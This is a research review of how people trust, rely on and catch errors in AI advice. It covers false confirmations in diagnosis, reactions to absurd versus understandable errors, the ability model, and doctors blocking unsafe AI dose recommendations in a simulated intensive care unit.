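*Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (Rosenbacke, 2025) uses the term "false confirmation" for cases where a wrong AI agrees with a wrong clinician. Eleven physicians diagnosed recurrent ear infections in children, first alone and then with an AI's advice, and made 330 diagnoses in all. False confirmations accounted for more than two-thirds of the errors. Rosenbacke also reanalysed 4,512 melanoma diagnoses by 109 clinicians and again found a large proportion of false confirmations.

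The physicians had made these errors before the AI confirmed them, so the AI didn't cause them. But a second opinion is supposed to catch such errors, and almost none of the physicians changed a wrong diagnosis after the AI confirmed it. Other researchers had proposed using AI as a second opinion and taking no further action when it agreed with the physician. Rosenbacke objects that this rule would let through the most common kind of error in the ear infection study.

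*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agreement changes how experts treat the advice. In the study, 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Pathologists do this by eye to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test, and if they overestimate, the test may miss a mutation. The experts first judged the images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an estimate from real software, which was very accurate on about half of the images and often wrong on the rest.

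The researchers then picked out cases where both the expert's unaided estimate and the final one were more than five percentage points off. In some of these cases, the software had made a similar mistake, with an estimate that was wrong in the same direction and within 15 points of the expert's. The software's estimate then had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer, and the expert's earlier estimate had 0.25. When the software was more than 15 points away from the expert, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. The experts were also more confident when the software had made a similar mistake (3.87 versus 3.24 on a five-point scale).

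The study probably overstates the difference in weights. When the software was close to the expert, the researchers counted only cases where the final answer was still wrong in the same direction, which left out any expert who overcame the shared mistake. They did not apply this filter to the distant cases. It is also hard to tell statistically which of two similar numbers a person followed. A simpler measure of reliance, which compares how far the final answer was from each estimate, showed a much smaller difference, 0.55 against 0.49. The gap in confidence might partly reflect easier images.

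The experts also had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Under time pressure they relied more on the software overall, but it mattered less whether the software agreed with them. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people in a hurry tend to accept advice whether or not it fits their own judgement. If so, a rushed reviewer may follow nonsensical advice they would have questioned with more time.

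People in other professions also prefer advice that agrees with them. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists put more trust in AI recommendations about which patients to prioritise, and accepted them more readily, when these matched their own judgement. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found the same of police officers. They note that when officers use their own judgement, they can correct a faulty recommendation, but a fair system is unlikely to correct their bias.

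### What reviewers learn without feedback

Reviewers who don't learn which recommendations were right may judge a system's accuracy by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked online workers to predict whether people at speed dating events would want to see their dates again. In the first 20 cases, most people felt sure of their answer, though the popular answer was sometimes wrong. The researchers arranged for a model to agree with the popular answer in 40%, 70% or all of these cases. Workers who knew nothing about the model's accuracy relied on it more when it had agreed with them more often. When the researchers told workers how accurate the model had been, its accuracy mattered most and agreement no longer affected how much they relied on it.

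Simulations suggest that judging a source by how well its reports fit one's beliefs does little to improve accuracy, even for someone who follows Bayes' rule at each step. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) simulated an agent that started with no opinion on a question, received ten reports from one source and adjusted its trust according to how well each report fitted its beliefs so far. It ended up roughly as accurate as an agent that kept its trust fixed at about two-thirds. The agent could not detect a source that was usually wrong, because the early false reports had already shaped the beliefs it used to judge later ones.

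Searching for outside evidence doesn't always help people judge a recommendation. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people without specialist knowledge long answers from an early version of GPT-4 and let them check the answers online. The participants knew that the model was usually, but not always, right. After searching, they were more confident in its answers, even when the answers were wrong.

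## Do absurd errors cost a system more trust than understandable ones?

Absurd errors usually reduce trust in a system more than understandable ones do, at least judging by what people say afterwards. The effect on what people do is smaller and less certain. When people bid money to use an AI tool, errors on easy tasks did not lower their bids significantly more than errors on hard tasks did.

### Errors on easy cases

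Psychologists studied this question in two experiments published in 2006, in which people looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on either the easy trials or the difficult ones. In the second, it made errors either on difficult trials only or on both easy and difficult trials, and the errors were either misses or false alarms.

In both experiments, people whose aid failed on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials too. They also did worse at the task overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects. The researchers suggested telling people what an aid is bad at, so they can better judge when it is more accurate than they are.

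Errors on easy tasks might do more damage simply because people notice them. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, showed 225 people sentences from descriptions of a laptop or a jacket that someone wanted to buy. Each sentence was labelled "laptop" or "jacket", and participants said whether the label was correct. The researchers had already tested how hard the sentences were to classify. Everyone could tell that a sentence about pockets and a hood described a jacket, but "I am going to buy a new cheap one" could have been about either.

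Three groups of 45 people saw the same 30 sentences, each with a label. In every group, 22 labels (73%) were correct and eight were wrong, but the wrong labels were on different sentences. Participants then estimated how many labels had been correct. The average estimate was 66% when the errors were on easy sentences, 73% when they were on difficult ones and 78% when they were on sentences that nobody could classify reliably.

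The participants had also accepted or rejected each label as they went, so we can compare the errors they noticed with those they later reported.

| Where the eight errors were | Labels people rejected | Labels people later thought were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| Difficult sentences | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| Unclassifiable sentences | 4.2 | 6.6 |

Participants remembered slightly fewer errors than they had rejected. If they had given extra weight to absurd errors, they should have remembered more. They seem to have thought less of the labels with easy errors because they caught nearly all of those errors but accepted most of the harder ones. Several said they had accepted a label whenever they were unsure.

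Ambiguous cases can also make a system that makes no errors seem less accurate. Another group saw the same 30 sentences, all correctly labeled, and thought that only 82% of the labels were right. When all the sentences were easy and all the labels were correct, the average estimate was 95%.

None of this shows that people judge machines harshly, because the researchers did not say who or what had chosen the labels.

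### Errors that people would also make

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed that a machine may make mistakes a person might make, but should avoid ones people would find absurd. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi tested how people respond to each kind in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022). They first asked 305 people to answer 50 questions in one of three tasks: whether a speed dater wanted to see their date again, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether the person in a photograph was over 21.

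The researchers then made three decision aids by changing some of the correct answers to wrong ones. A human-like aid was wrong on the questions that people most often got wrong. A reversed aid made only easy-task errors, on the questions that people most often got right. A third aid made its errors at random. All three were equally accurate. In one version of the experiment they were as accurate as the majority vote of the first group of people, which was right 60% to 76% of the time depending on the task, and in another they were right 84% of the time.

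In the main experiment, 596 people answered each question, saw the aid's advice and then gave a final answer. For the first 25 questions, they found out afterwards whether they and the aid had been right. For the other 25, they got no feedback but gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one.

People rated the human-like aid as more useful, more accurate and more predictable than the reversed one. They thought it was about six percentage points more accurate, although the two were equally accurate. The random aid scored about as well as the human-like one on usefulness and accuracy, so the gap in those two ratings came mainly from people rating the reversed aid lower.

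When the aid disagreed with someone's first answer, people switched to the human-like aid's answer 43% of the time, the random aid's 31% of the time and the reversed aid's 26% of the time. The aids disagreed with different people, which may explain some of the gap. People may also have stopped listening to the reversed aid after seeing it make silly mistakes.

Suppose 95 out of 100 people correctly say that the man in a photograph is over 21. The human-like aid also gets it right and contradicts only the other five, while the reversed aid gets it wrong and contradicts the 95. If only 30 people get a misleading photograph right, the human-like aid gets it wrong and contradicts those 30, while the reversed aid gets it right and contradicts the other 70. In both cases the human-like aid contradicts the smaller group. People who give the less common answer are probably less sure of it on average,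 and people who are less sure switch more readily, whatever they think of the adviser.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also analysed right and wrong advice separately, which allows a partial test. Their estimates imply that people switched to opposing advice at these rates:

| Aid | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 47% | 34% |
| Random | 37% | 21% |
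| Reversed | 36% | 12% |

The most useful comparison is between the random and reversed aids when they were right. Correct advice can only contradict people who are wrong, and most of those people are answering hard questions. The reversed aid was right on the hard questions and the random aid was right on most of them, so their corrections went to similar people on similar questions. People thought less of the reversed aid, but they accepted its corrections about as often as the random aid's.

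This suggests that the aid's poor reputation mattered little when it was right, and that much of the gap between 43% and 26% came from which people the aids contradicted. To settle this, we would need to compare people who gave the same answer to the same question and then received the same advice from different aids.

The reversed aid's advice also conflicted with people's answers in 57% of cases, compared with 26% for the human-like aid. Although people followed a smaller share of that conflicting advice, the reversed aid changed more of their answers overall.

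### Human projection

A mistake on an easy question is stronger evidence of low ability than a mistake on a hard one. Suppose a strong student gets 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 80% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones right. You meet one of them at random. If the student gets a hard question wrong, the odds are two to one that it is the weak student, because the weak student fails 80% of hard questions and the strong one 40%. If the student gets an easy question wrong, the odds are twenty to one, because the failure rates are 20% and 1%.

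This reasoning works for an AI system only if it finds the same questions hard. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, use the term human projection for the assumption that what is hard or similar for people is also hard or similar for an AI system. They write the difficulty that a person expects an AI to have with a task as

expected difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI,

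where λ is the degree of projection. Someone with a λ of 0 knows what the AI finds difficult, and someone with a λ of 1 judges it entirely by human standards.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested for projection by giving a 2023 version of ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. It got 82% right and failed about as often on questions that people found easy as on those they found hard.

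People expected ChatGPT to do worse on questions that are harder for humans. On average, 911 participants gave it about a 90% chance of answering the easiest questions correctly and about a 65% chance on the hardest. Another 222 participants made the same estimates for a randomly chosen person, and as the questions got harder, their estimates fell about twice as steeply as those for ChatGPT. This could be because people only partly project human difficulty onto a machine, or because they think machines are better at mathematics in general.

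The researchers then looked at how people reacted to a single success or failure. Participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of getting a hard question right, saw how it had done on a different question and then revised their estimate. About 9% of people got the easy questions wrong, while most people got the hard ones wrong. The researchers estimated that failing an easy question lowered expectations of ChatGPT by about five percentage points more than failing a hard one, compared with a difference of about 11 points for a human test-taker.

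Projection can also increase trust. Expectations of ChatGPT rose about 13 points more when it got a hard question right than when it got an easy one right. In another experiment, participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI and saw whether their choice succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best plan was to give the easy problems to the person and the hard ones to the AI.

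At the end, participants chose who should solve a final set of easy problems and a final set of hard ones. When the researchers called the AI Morgan and presented it in a human-like way, 34% of participants gave it both sets. When they called it a black box, only 15% did. Presumably some people saw Morgan beat humans at the hard problems and concluded it was also better at the easy ones. The groups were small, with 59 and 58 people, but an earlier pair of groups with about 150 people each showed a similar difference.

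### A chatbot for parents

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested projection with a real chatbot called Dewey, on a parenting website founded by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey finds the closest match to a user's question in a library of prepared questions and shows the answer to that match, which staff have already checked. When Dewey makes a mistake, it therefore gives good advice about something else.

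For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about whether to put the seat in the front or the back of the car is useless but understandable. An answer about the best brand of baby food is equally useless and much stranger. The researchers labelled about 2,200 real conversations to find pairs like this, in which two users had asked the same question in different words and received different wrong answers. Parents then rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question that way. The researchers kept five pairs in which the answers were about equally useless but one was much more reasonable.

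In the experiment, 905 people who were parents or hoped to be soon each read five conversations. Everyone saw the same three useful answers, followed by two useless ones. For the useless answers, 451 participants saw the more reasonable ones from the pairs, and 454 saw the less reasonable ones. People's estimates of how often Dewey was right fell 80% further after the less reasonable answers than after the more reasonable ones, and their trust ratings fell 75% further.

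Participants could then choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable errors, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones (p = 0.005). Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used the chatbot. That is only about 15 people compared with six, so the difference in later use is much less certain.

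This experiment is the best evidence that an error's strangeness itself reduces trust in a system. With the laptop and jacket labels, people may have just noticed more of the easy errors. In this experiment, the two groups saw the same number of failures, and other parents had rated the answers as equally useless. Dreyfuss and Raux do not call the participants' reaction a mistake, because people who know little about a system may have no better guide than how a person would perform.

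### When easy errors did not lower bids

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues expected to find the same pattern when people had money at stake. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Each participant watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. The tool failed either on the simplest diagrams, such as three boxes in a row, or on the most complex, such as seven boxes with a fork.

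Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, naming the most they would pay for each new diagram. The computer picked a random price. If their bid was at least that high, they paid the price, wrote the instructions and earned 50 cents if the tool drew the diagram correctly. Participants do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth, because the bid decides only whether they play, not how much they pay. Someone who thinks the tool has a 50% chance of success should bid about 25 cents.

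More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. But the difficulty of the diagrams the tool had failed on made little difference. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.161). The gap did not widen as the number of errors rose.

Easy errors lowered people's expectations in surveys taken before and after the task (p = 0.036). However, the surveys asked about AI in general, with statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity", not about the diagram tool. The p-value also comes from a one-sided test, which tests only for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

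Another experiment found that errors on an easy task can even help a system. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) asked 611 people to play a farmer who predicts how much water two made-up crops need. The researchers gave participants a simple rule that let them predict one crop's needs fairly well, but left them to work out the other's from experience. Participants could hand either prediction to an AI.

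When the AI made systematic errors on the easy crop, people became more willing to let it handle the hard one, the opposite of what happened with the target-detection aid. Perhaps people saw the AI as a specialist in the crop they found difficult. Errors on the hard crop made people less willing to hand over the easy crop, even though the AI still predicted the easy crop as well as possible.

### Why the results differ

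Part of the conflict may come from what the researchers measured. Papenmeier and colleagues asked people how accurate the labels had been, which *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) treats as an indirect measure of trust. But people can distrust a system and still rely on it. In the study of human-like and reversed aids, people rated the reversed aid lower than the random one but took correct advice from both about equally often.

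Bids may also be too insensitive to reflect a subtle difference between kinds of error, because they varied little even with the number of errors. A tool that fails once in ten attempts should be worth up to 45 cents to someone who expects the same success rate and isn't worried about risk, and one that fails five times should be worth up to 25 cents. The actual bids differed by only six cents instead of 20. Participants wrote their own instructions, so their bids may have reflected their view of their own skill as much as the tool's.

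The average bid could also hide a sensible reaction. Participants bid on two easy diagrams, four of medium difficulty and two hard ones. Someone who noticed that the tool fails on easy diagrams might bid less for those and more for the hard ones, and the changes would partly cancel out in the average.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect. Anthis and colleagues recruited enough people to have a good chance of detecting a difference of about five cents, or 0.3 standard deviations. The fall from 49% to 39% in the parenting experiment corresponds to about 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly three cents on the same scale. Anthis and colleagues found a difference of between one and two cents, but with enough uncertainty that the true figure could be close to three, so the two experiments may not disagree. For comparison, seeing two more errors lowered bids by two or three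 cents.

The errors also differed. An answer about baby food to a question about car seats is absurd to anyone who reads it. A tool that fails to draw three boxes in a row has failed an easy task, but the faulty diagram may not look any stranger than one with seven boxes. The diagram tasks also covered a narrow range of difficulty, whereas the mathematics questions ranged from ones almost everyone got right to ones almost everyone got wrong.

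Errors also differ in ways that have little to do with absurdity. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people play military operators or social media moderators and review an AI's verdicts on 14 images. For most participants, the AI raised one false alarm. Trust depended on how serious the false alarm was and when it came, and the order of the results mattered especially in the less risky setting. In the parenting experiment, both groups saw the failures last, which may have made them weigh more heavily than they would in ordinary use.

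The size of an error can also matter. Erlei and colleagues compared an AI that was often slightly wrong with one that was occasionally very wrong. They found moderate evidence that people were more willing to let the AI handle the hard crop when its errors were small and constant. The researchers attribute this to people having less confidence in themselves when near-perfect predictions were rare, so the result may not mean that people dislike large errors.

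Anthis and colleagues suggest another explanation, which separates two properties of an error pattern. Alignment is how well the pattern matches what the user expected. Clarity is how sure the user is about what the system can and cannot do. A calculator can multiply huge numbers but cannot hold a conversation, so it is nothing like a person, yet people rely on it because they know exactly what it is good for. On this view, a strange pattern of errors does the most harm when users can't work out what it is.

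This fits several of the results. In the diagram experiment, participants saw the tasks in order of difficulty, so they could easily see that the tool failed at one end of the range. In the farming experiment, the errors were all about one named crop. In the study of speed daters, defendants and photographs, the questions came in random order, and people found the reversed aid hard to predict even after feedback on 25 cases. The parents saw two odd answers and could not tell what had caused them or when the next would come.

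But these experiments differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Anthis and colleagues propose a direct test in which some participants would see errors that depend on something easy to miss, such as an unusual character in a label. They expect a hidden pattern to reduce reliance more than a merely surprising one.

Familiarity with AI may matter too. In the diagram experiment, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, while people who followed the subject more closely did not. This was one of dozens of comparisons the researchers made after seeing the main result, although it remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. If this finding holds up, easy errors may reduce trust less as more people learn that AI systems can fail at simple things. The mathematics experiments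 took place in 2023 and 2024, when fewer people had much experience of such failures.

Nearly all the participants in these studies were lay people, and most signed up through websites that pay research participants. The parents knew about parenting but were not professional reviewers, and the people who predicted reoffending were not judges. Professionals might react differently, partly because an error that seems understandable to a lay person may look absurd to a professional. Professionals also get to know a system over months of use, while the parents in the chatbot experiment saw only five answers.

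## What does one absurd error reveal about a system's other advice?

One absurd error is a good reason to distrust a system's other advice if good systems rarely make such errors, or if whatever caused it affects other cases too. Otherwise, it is not much stronger evidence than any other mistake. The parents who turned away from a chatbot after two odd answers may have been right, but that depends on facts about the chatbot that they had no way of knowing.

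### The ability model

Dreyfuss and Raux describe the reasoning behind such reactions with what they call the ability model, which borrows from how exam boards score students. The model gives each adviser a single level of ability and each task a single level of difficulty. It assumes that more able advisers do at least as well as less able ones on every task, and that nobody does better on a harder task than on an easier one. As in the earlier example of the two students, failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, and succeeding at a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than succeeding at an easy one.

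A standard formula from exam research, the Rasch model, has these properties:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

On an easy task with a difficulty of −3, a strong adviser with an ability of 2 fails 0.7% of the time, and a weak one with an ability of −1 fails 12% of the time, about 18 times as often. On a hard task with a difficulty of 2, the strong adviser fails 50% of the time and the weak one 95%, less than twice as often.

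How much one failure should matter also depends on what the reviewer believed beforehand. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that a new adviser is strong. Of 1,000 such advisers, 800 would be strong and 200 weak. Strong advisers fail 1% of the cases that people find easy and 40% of those that people find hard, while weak advisers fail 20% and 70%. In the last row of the table, strong advisers instead fail 10% of all cases and weak ones 30%, regardless of how hard the cases are for people.

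| Case the adviser fails | Strong advisers that fail it | Weak advisers that fail it | Chance that an adviser that failed is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 40 | 17% |
| Hard | 320 | 140 | 70% |
| Any, if human difficulty is irrelevant | 80 | 60 | 57% |

Before any failure, the reviewer should expect the adviser to get 54% of hard cases right. This falls to 51% after a failure on a hard case and to 35% after a failure on an easy one. If how hard a case is for humans has no bearing on the adviser's success, one failure of either kind lowers the expected success rate from 86% to 81%, which is little reason to abandon the adviser.

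An adviser should also lose far less trust for failing an easy case after months of good work than for the same error on its first day. If it had already got 20 easy cases right, failing one would leave a 93% chance that it was strong, compared with 17% without that record.

### When the model fits a machine

The 17% figure applies to a machine only if good machines rarely fail the cases that people find easy. The version of ChatGPT that Dreyfuss and Raux tested failed easy questions about as often as hard ones, so the figure does not apply to it.

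Results on other exams are more mixed. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* used the results of 21 models to estimate the difficulty of questions from four exams for machines. The correlation between difficulty for machines and difficulty for students ranged from 0.13 on a medical licensing exam to 0.39 on a school mathematics test. But the mismatch came mostly from questions that were hard for students and easy for the models. On the medical exam, 70% of the questions in the hardest third were each solved by over 90% of the models. On each exam, at most 1.3% of the questions in the easiest third were missed by more than half of the models. On tests like these, failing an easy question might well indicate a weak model, although the 1.3% figure leaves out errors that only a few models made.

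How hard a task is for models compared with people can also vary within one job. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compared people and models as judges of written summaries. For judging consistency, 75% of the items were hard for models and 51% were hard for people. For coherence, 35% were hard for models and 57% were hard for people. A model that misjudges a summary's consistency may have failed at something people find easier, so the mistake is weaker evidence about its other judgements than the same mistake by a person would be.

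The ability model also requires that the same ability governs both the case the system failed and the case at hand. Comparisons between models give this some support, since models that do badly on one test tend to do badly on others. This is partly because older models do worse on nearly everything. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations, each scored on the same twelve benchmarks, and found that a single dimension accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the figure at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

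However, these figures come from average scores, so they can't show whether a model that fails one question is more likely to fail the next. Some abilities also vary separately. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found three distinct abilities across 134 models and eight safety benchmarks. How strictly a model refused requests had almost no correlation with how truthful it was (0.01). A chatbot may look foolish when it refuses to answer a harmless question, but that isn't evidence that its other answers are false.

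*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* treats reliability as local rather than as a general ability. In its model, the system has the correct answers to scattered tasks and estimates the answers in between, so its errors are largest in the middle of wide gaps. The paper compares this to a bridge whose spans alternate between two metres and eight. The average span is five metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, where the planks sag. A walker who can see the supports can use the short spans and avoid the long ones.

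If a system is like this, one absurd error is a reason to avoid using it for similar tasks, but not for others. It is hard to tell which tasks are similar for the machine. According to the paper, users may take a long time to learn this when tasks differ in many ways.

An absurd error is informative only if the reviewer came across it in ordinary use. An adviser that fails 1% of easy cases will almost certainly fail at least one of 1,000 such cases, and so will an adviser that fails 20%. An online post showing the silliest answer someone could find among thousands is therefore almost no help in telling a strong system from a weak one.

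### How people generalise from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what people infer from a single answer. They use the term "human generalization function" for how people use a model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples from 79 kinds of test.

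For most pairs of questions picked at random, people did not change their estimate. The researchers trained a small language model on the responses to predict when people would change it. On average, the model gave a 46% probability of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, it predicted that a wrong answer about chemistry would probably change what people expected on a question about metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom would not change what they expected on arithmetic.

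If a system answers a basic question about colour correctly, people are unlikely to change their minds about whether it can answer a complex chemistry question. They are more likely to do so if it gets the colour question wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people generalise from mathematics to physics but not to literature because they think mathematical ability is more closely related to ability in physics.

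These inferences can also make people trust a system too much. In one example, people who saw the model Llama 2 calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it then got wrong. In another, the model correctly tracked which football players had swapped positions but failed on an almost identical problem.

Vafa and colleagues point out that a more capable model can do worse in practice. For example, one model might only be able to do arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model can do more, but a user who sees it solve multivariable problems will probably also give it the simpler single-variable ones, which it will get wrong.

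The evidence that this happened with real models is thin. The researchers simulated users' expectations of eight models and scored how well those expectations matched the models' answers. GPT-4 scored best when the simulated users relied on a model they thought more likely right than wrong, and worst when they required 99% confidence. But under the stricter standard, all eight scores were between 0.379 and 0.392, based on 500 pairs of questions, so the ranking means little. A later laboratory experiment, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), found that people predicted other people's choices much more accurately than an AI's.

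### The argument from strange error

Some philosophers think an absurd error matters in itself, not only as evidence of how often the system will be wrong. In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) call an error strange if it results from something in the input that people would not notice or would consider irrelevant, and if it would strike people who knew the right answer as radically wrong.

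In one medical example, an AI relies on an obscure pattern in a scan and diagnoses meningitis in a patient who has a brain tumour. A doctor who doesn't yet know about the tumour might find that diagnosis reasonable, so a strange error can also be plausible.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine an oncologist and an AI that disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. The oncologist gets 950 out of 1,000 such judgements right and the AI gets 990. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right. By that standard, the AI's judgement is better justified.

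Rathkopf and Heinrichs disagree, drawing on a thought experiment by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Roger is almost always right about whether a picture shows a cube, but he occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. We would start to doubt whether his beliefs about cubes were justified. We don't have to think about what the errors are like with most people, because we make the same kinds of mistakes and know roughly how bad they get. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that with a machine, we have to consider what its errors are like as well as how many it makes.

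They don't recommend distrusting AI in general. They consider allowing only systems whose answers never stray more than a set distance from the truth, but see two problems with this rule. Testing cannot prove that a system will never exceed the limit, and the rule might exclude accurate systems in favour of less accurate ones that make more ordinary mistakes.

The Roger example seems to confuse how likely an answer is to be right with how much harm a wrong one does. If we know Roger's error rate from a large sample, that rate already includes the hippopotamus error. The AI makes ten errors for every 50 by the oncologist, so it would be the worse adviser only if its errors did more than five times as much harm on average. That could happen, and it would be a good reason not to use the AI, but it would not make the AI's next answer any less likely to be right.

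Humphreys held that one extreme error can be enough to stop regarding an algorithm as reliable, however rare such errors are. Durán (2025) argues instead, in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, that such an error happens when one of the grounds for judging the algorithm reliable, such as formal checks of its code, is inadequate, incorrect or missing. On this view, the error is a reason to find out which ground failed or was missing, and the decision to keep relying on the algorithm should depend on what reviewers find.

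This is a better guide than abandoning the system at once, but it doesn't settle how the oncologist should treat the current patient. If the two advisers' errors are unrelated, the AI is right in about 84% of their disagreements. But suppose this is a textbook case, the kind the oncologist gets wrong only once in 1,000. If the AI still errs once in 100 such cases, it is right in only 9% of disagreements about them. If it errs once in 10,000, it is right in 91%.

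Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler (2024) argue in *Percentages and reasons* that doctors usually know how hard a case is for them, but strange errors leave them unable to tell how hard it is for the AI. The paper gives the example of an image classifier that labelled a dragonfly a manhole cover with 99% confidence, a mistake that nobody would have predicted from looking at the picture. In some experiments people could predict a machine's misclassifications, but Herrmann and colleagues doubt that this would carry over to medicine, partly because the pictures in those experiments varied so much in style.

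### When an absurd error points to a wider fault

An absurd answer can be a sign that something is wrong with the data. Suppose a clinic's software slips by one row, so that every patient on a list gets the advice meant for the next one. The software recommends a prostate examination for a woman, which is obviously absurd. The same fault makes it recommend somebody else's blood pressure tablets for the man below her, and that advice looks fine.

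Suppose one list in 200 slips, and 20% of the recommendations on a slipped list are absurd, compared with one in 1,000 on a normal list. If a reviewer checks one recommendation and finds it absurd, the chance that the list has slipped rises from 0.5% to about 50%. The reviewer should then distrust every recommendation on the list, including the ones that look sensible. Once someone has corrected the list, the error is no longer a reason to distrust the system's medical advice.

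An absurd error can also show that a system is working in conditions it was not built for. Durán describes the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software came from the older Ariane 4 and could not store the new rocket's higher horizontal velocity. The software's success on Ariane 4 flights was no evidence that it would work on a rocket that flew differently. A face recognition system that relies on the shape of the mouth would fail similarly once people started wearing masks.

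The fault may also lie in what the system has learned. Durán cites an image classifier that told wolves from huskies using the snow in the background. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that people may be justified in believing an accurate model that relies on the wrong features, but don't gain knowledge from it, because luck is built into how it reaches its answers. If the system labels one husky in snow a wolf, and the reviewer finds that snow was the cause, the reviewer can expect the same mistake with other huskies in snow. The reviewer should also doubt the system's correct answers about wolves, since it may have got them right only because of the snow.

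Which of a system's other advice reviewers should doubt depends on what caused the error. When the Kenyan system flagged a blood oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal in Nairobi, it was probably applying a sea-level standard, so clinicians there had reason to doubt all its comments on oxygen readings near 95%. Its misreading of the abbreviation FGC was much stranger, but it gave them little reason to doubt the system's advice about antibiotics, though they did have reason to check other notes containing FGC.

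## Which wrong recommendations do experts catch, and which get through?

Experts stop most dangerously extreme recommendations. In a simulated intensive care unit, doctors blocked 83% of the extreme doses recommended. Experts usually catch a smaller share of wrong recommendations that are closer to normal practice, from about 20% to 65%. However, researchers have measured this on very different tasks, and they don't all define catching an error the same way.

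### Extreme doses in intensive care

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 intensive care doctors, one at a time, in a simulated ward. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient was a mannequin, a researcher played the nurse, and the doctor could consult a chart, a handover note and a working monitor. The doctor chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. An AI system then displayed the doses it recommended, and the doctor could revise theirs. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop a machine from giving the AI's doses automatically.

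The researchers made up the AI's recommendations. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which called for far too much or too little of one or both drugs. For example, the AI might recommend sharply increasing the vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Some of those who let an unsafe dose through asked for a senior colleague's opinion, and counting them raises the figure for unsafe doses to 92%. The paper's summary compares this 92% with the 29%, which overstates how well doctors told unsafe doses from safe ones, because they also asked for help after 36% of the safe recommendations. Counting those requests would raise the figure for safe doses to between 36% and 65%, depending on how many doctors both stopped the dose and asked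 for help.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded where half of the doctors looked. These doctors looked at the AI's screen more when the recommendation was unsafe, but they didn't look more at its explanations or go back to the chart, the monitor or the patient. They could probably tell from the dose itself that something was wrong.

A doctor can reject a recommended dose and still be influenced by it. After an unsafe recommendation, doctors changed their own vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after a safe one. The unsafe doses were much further from what the doctors had prescribed, so moving even a small part of the way towards them meant a large change in dose. The doctors who changed their doses most tended to be those who asked for help.

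In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse also tried three times to change the doctor's mind about stopping the dose. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted an unsafe dose they had meant to stop.

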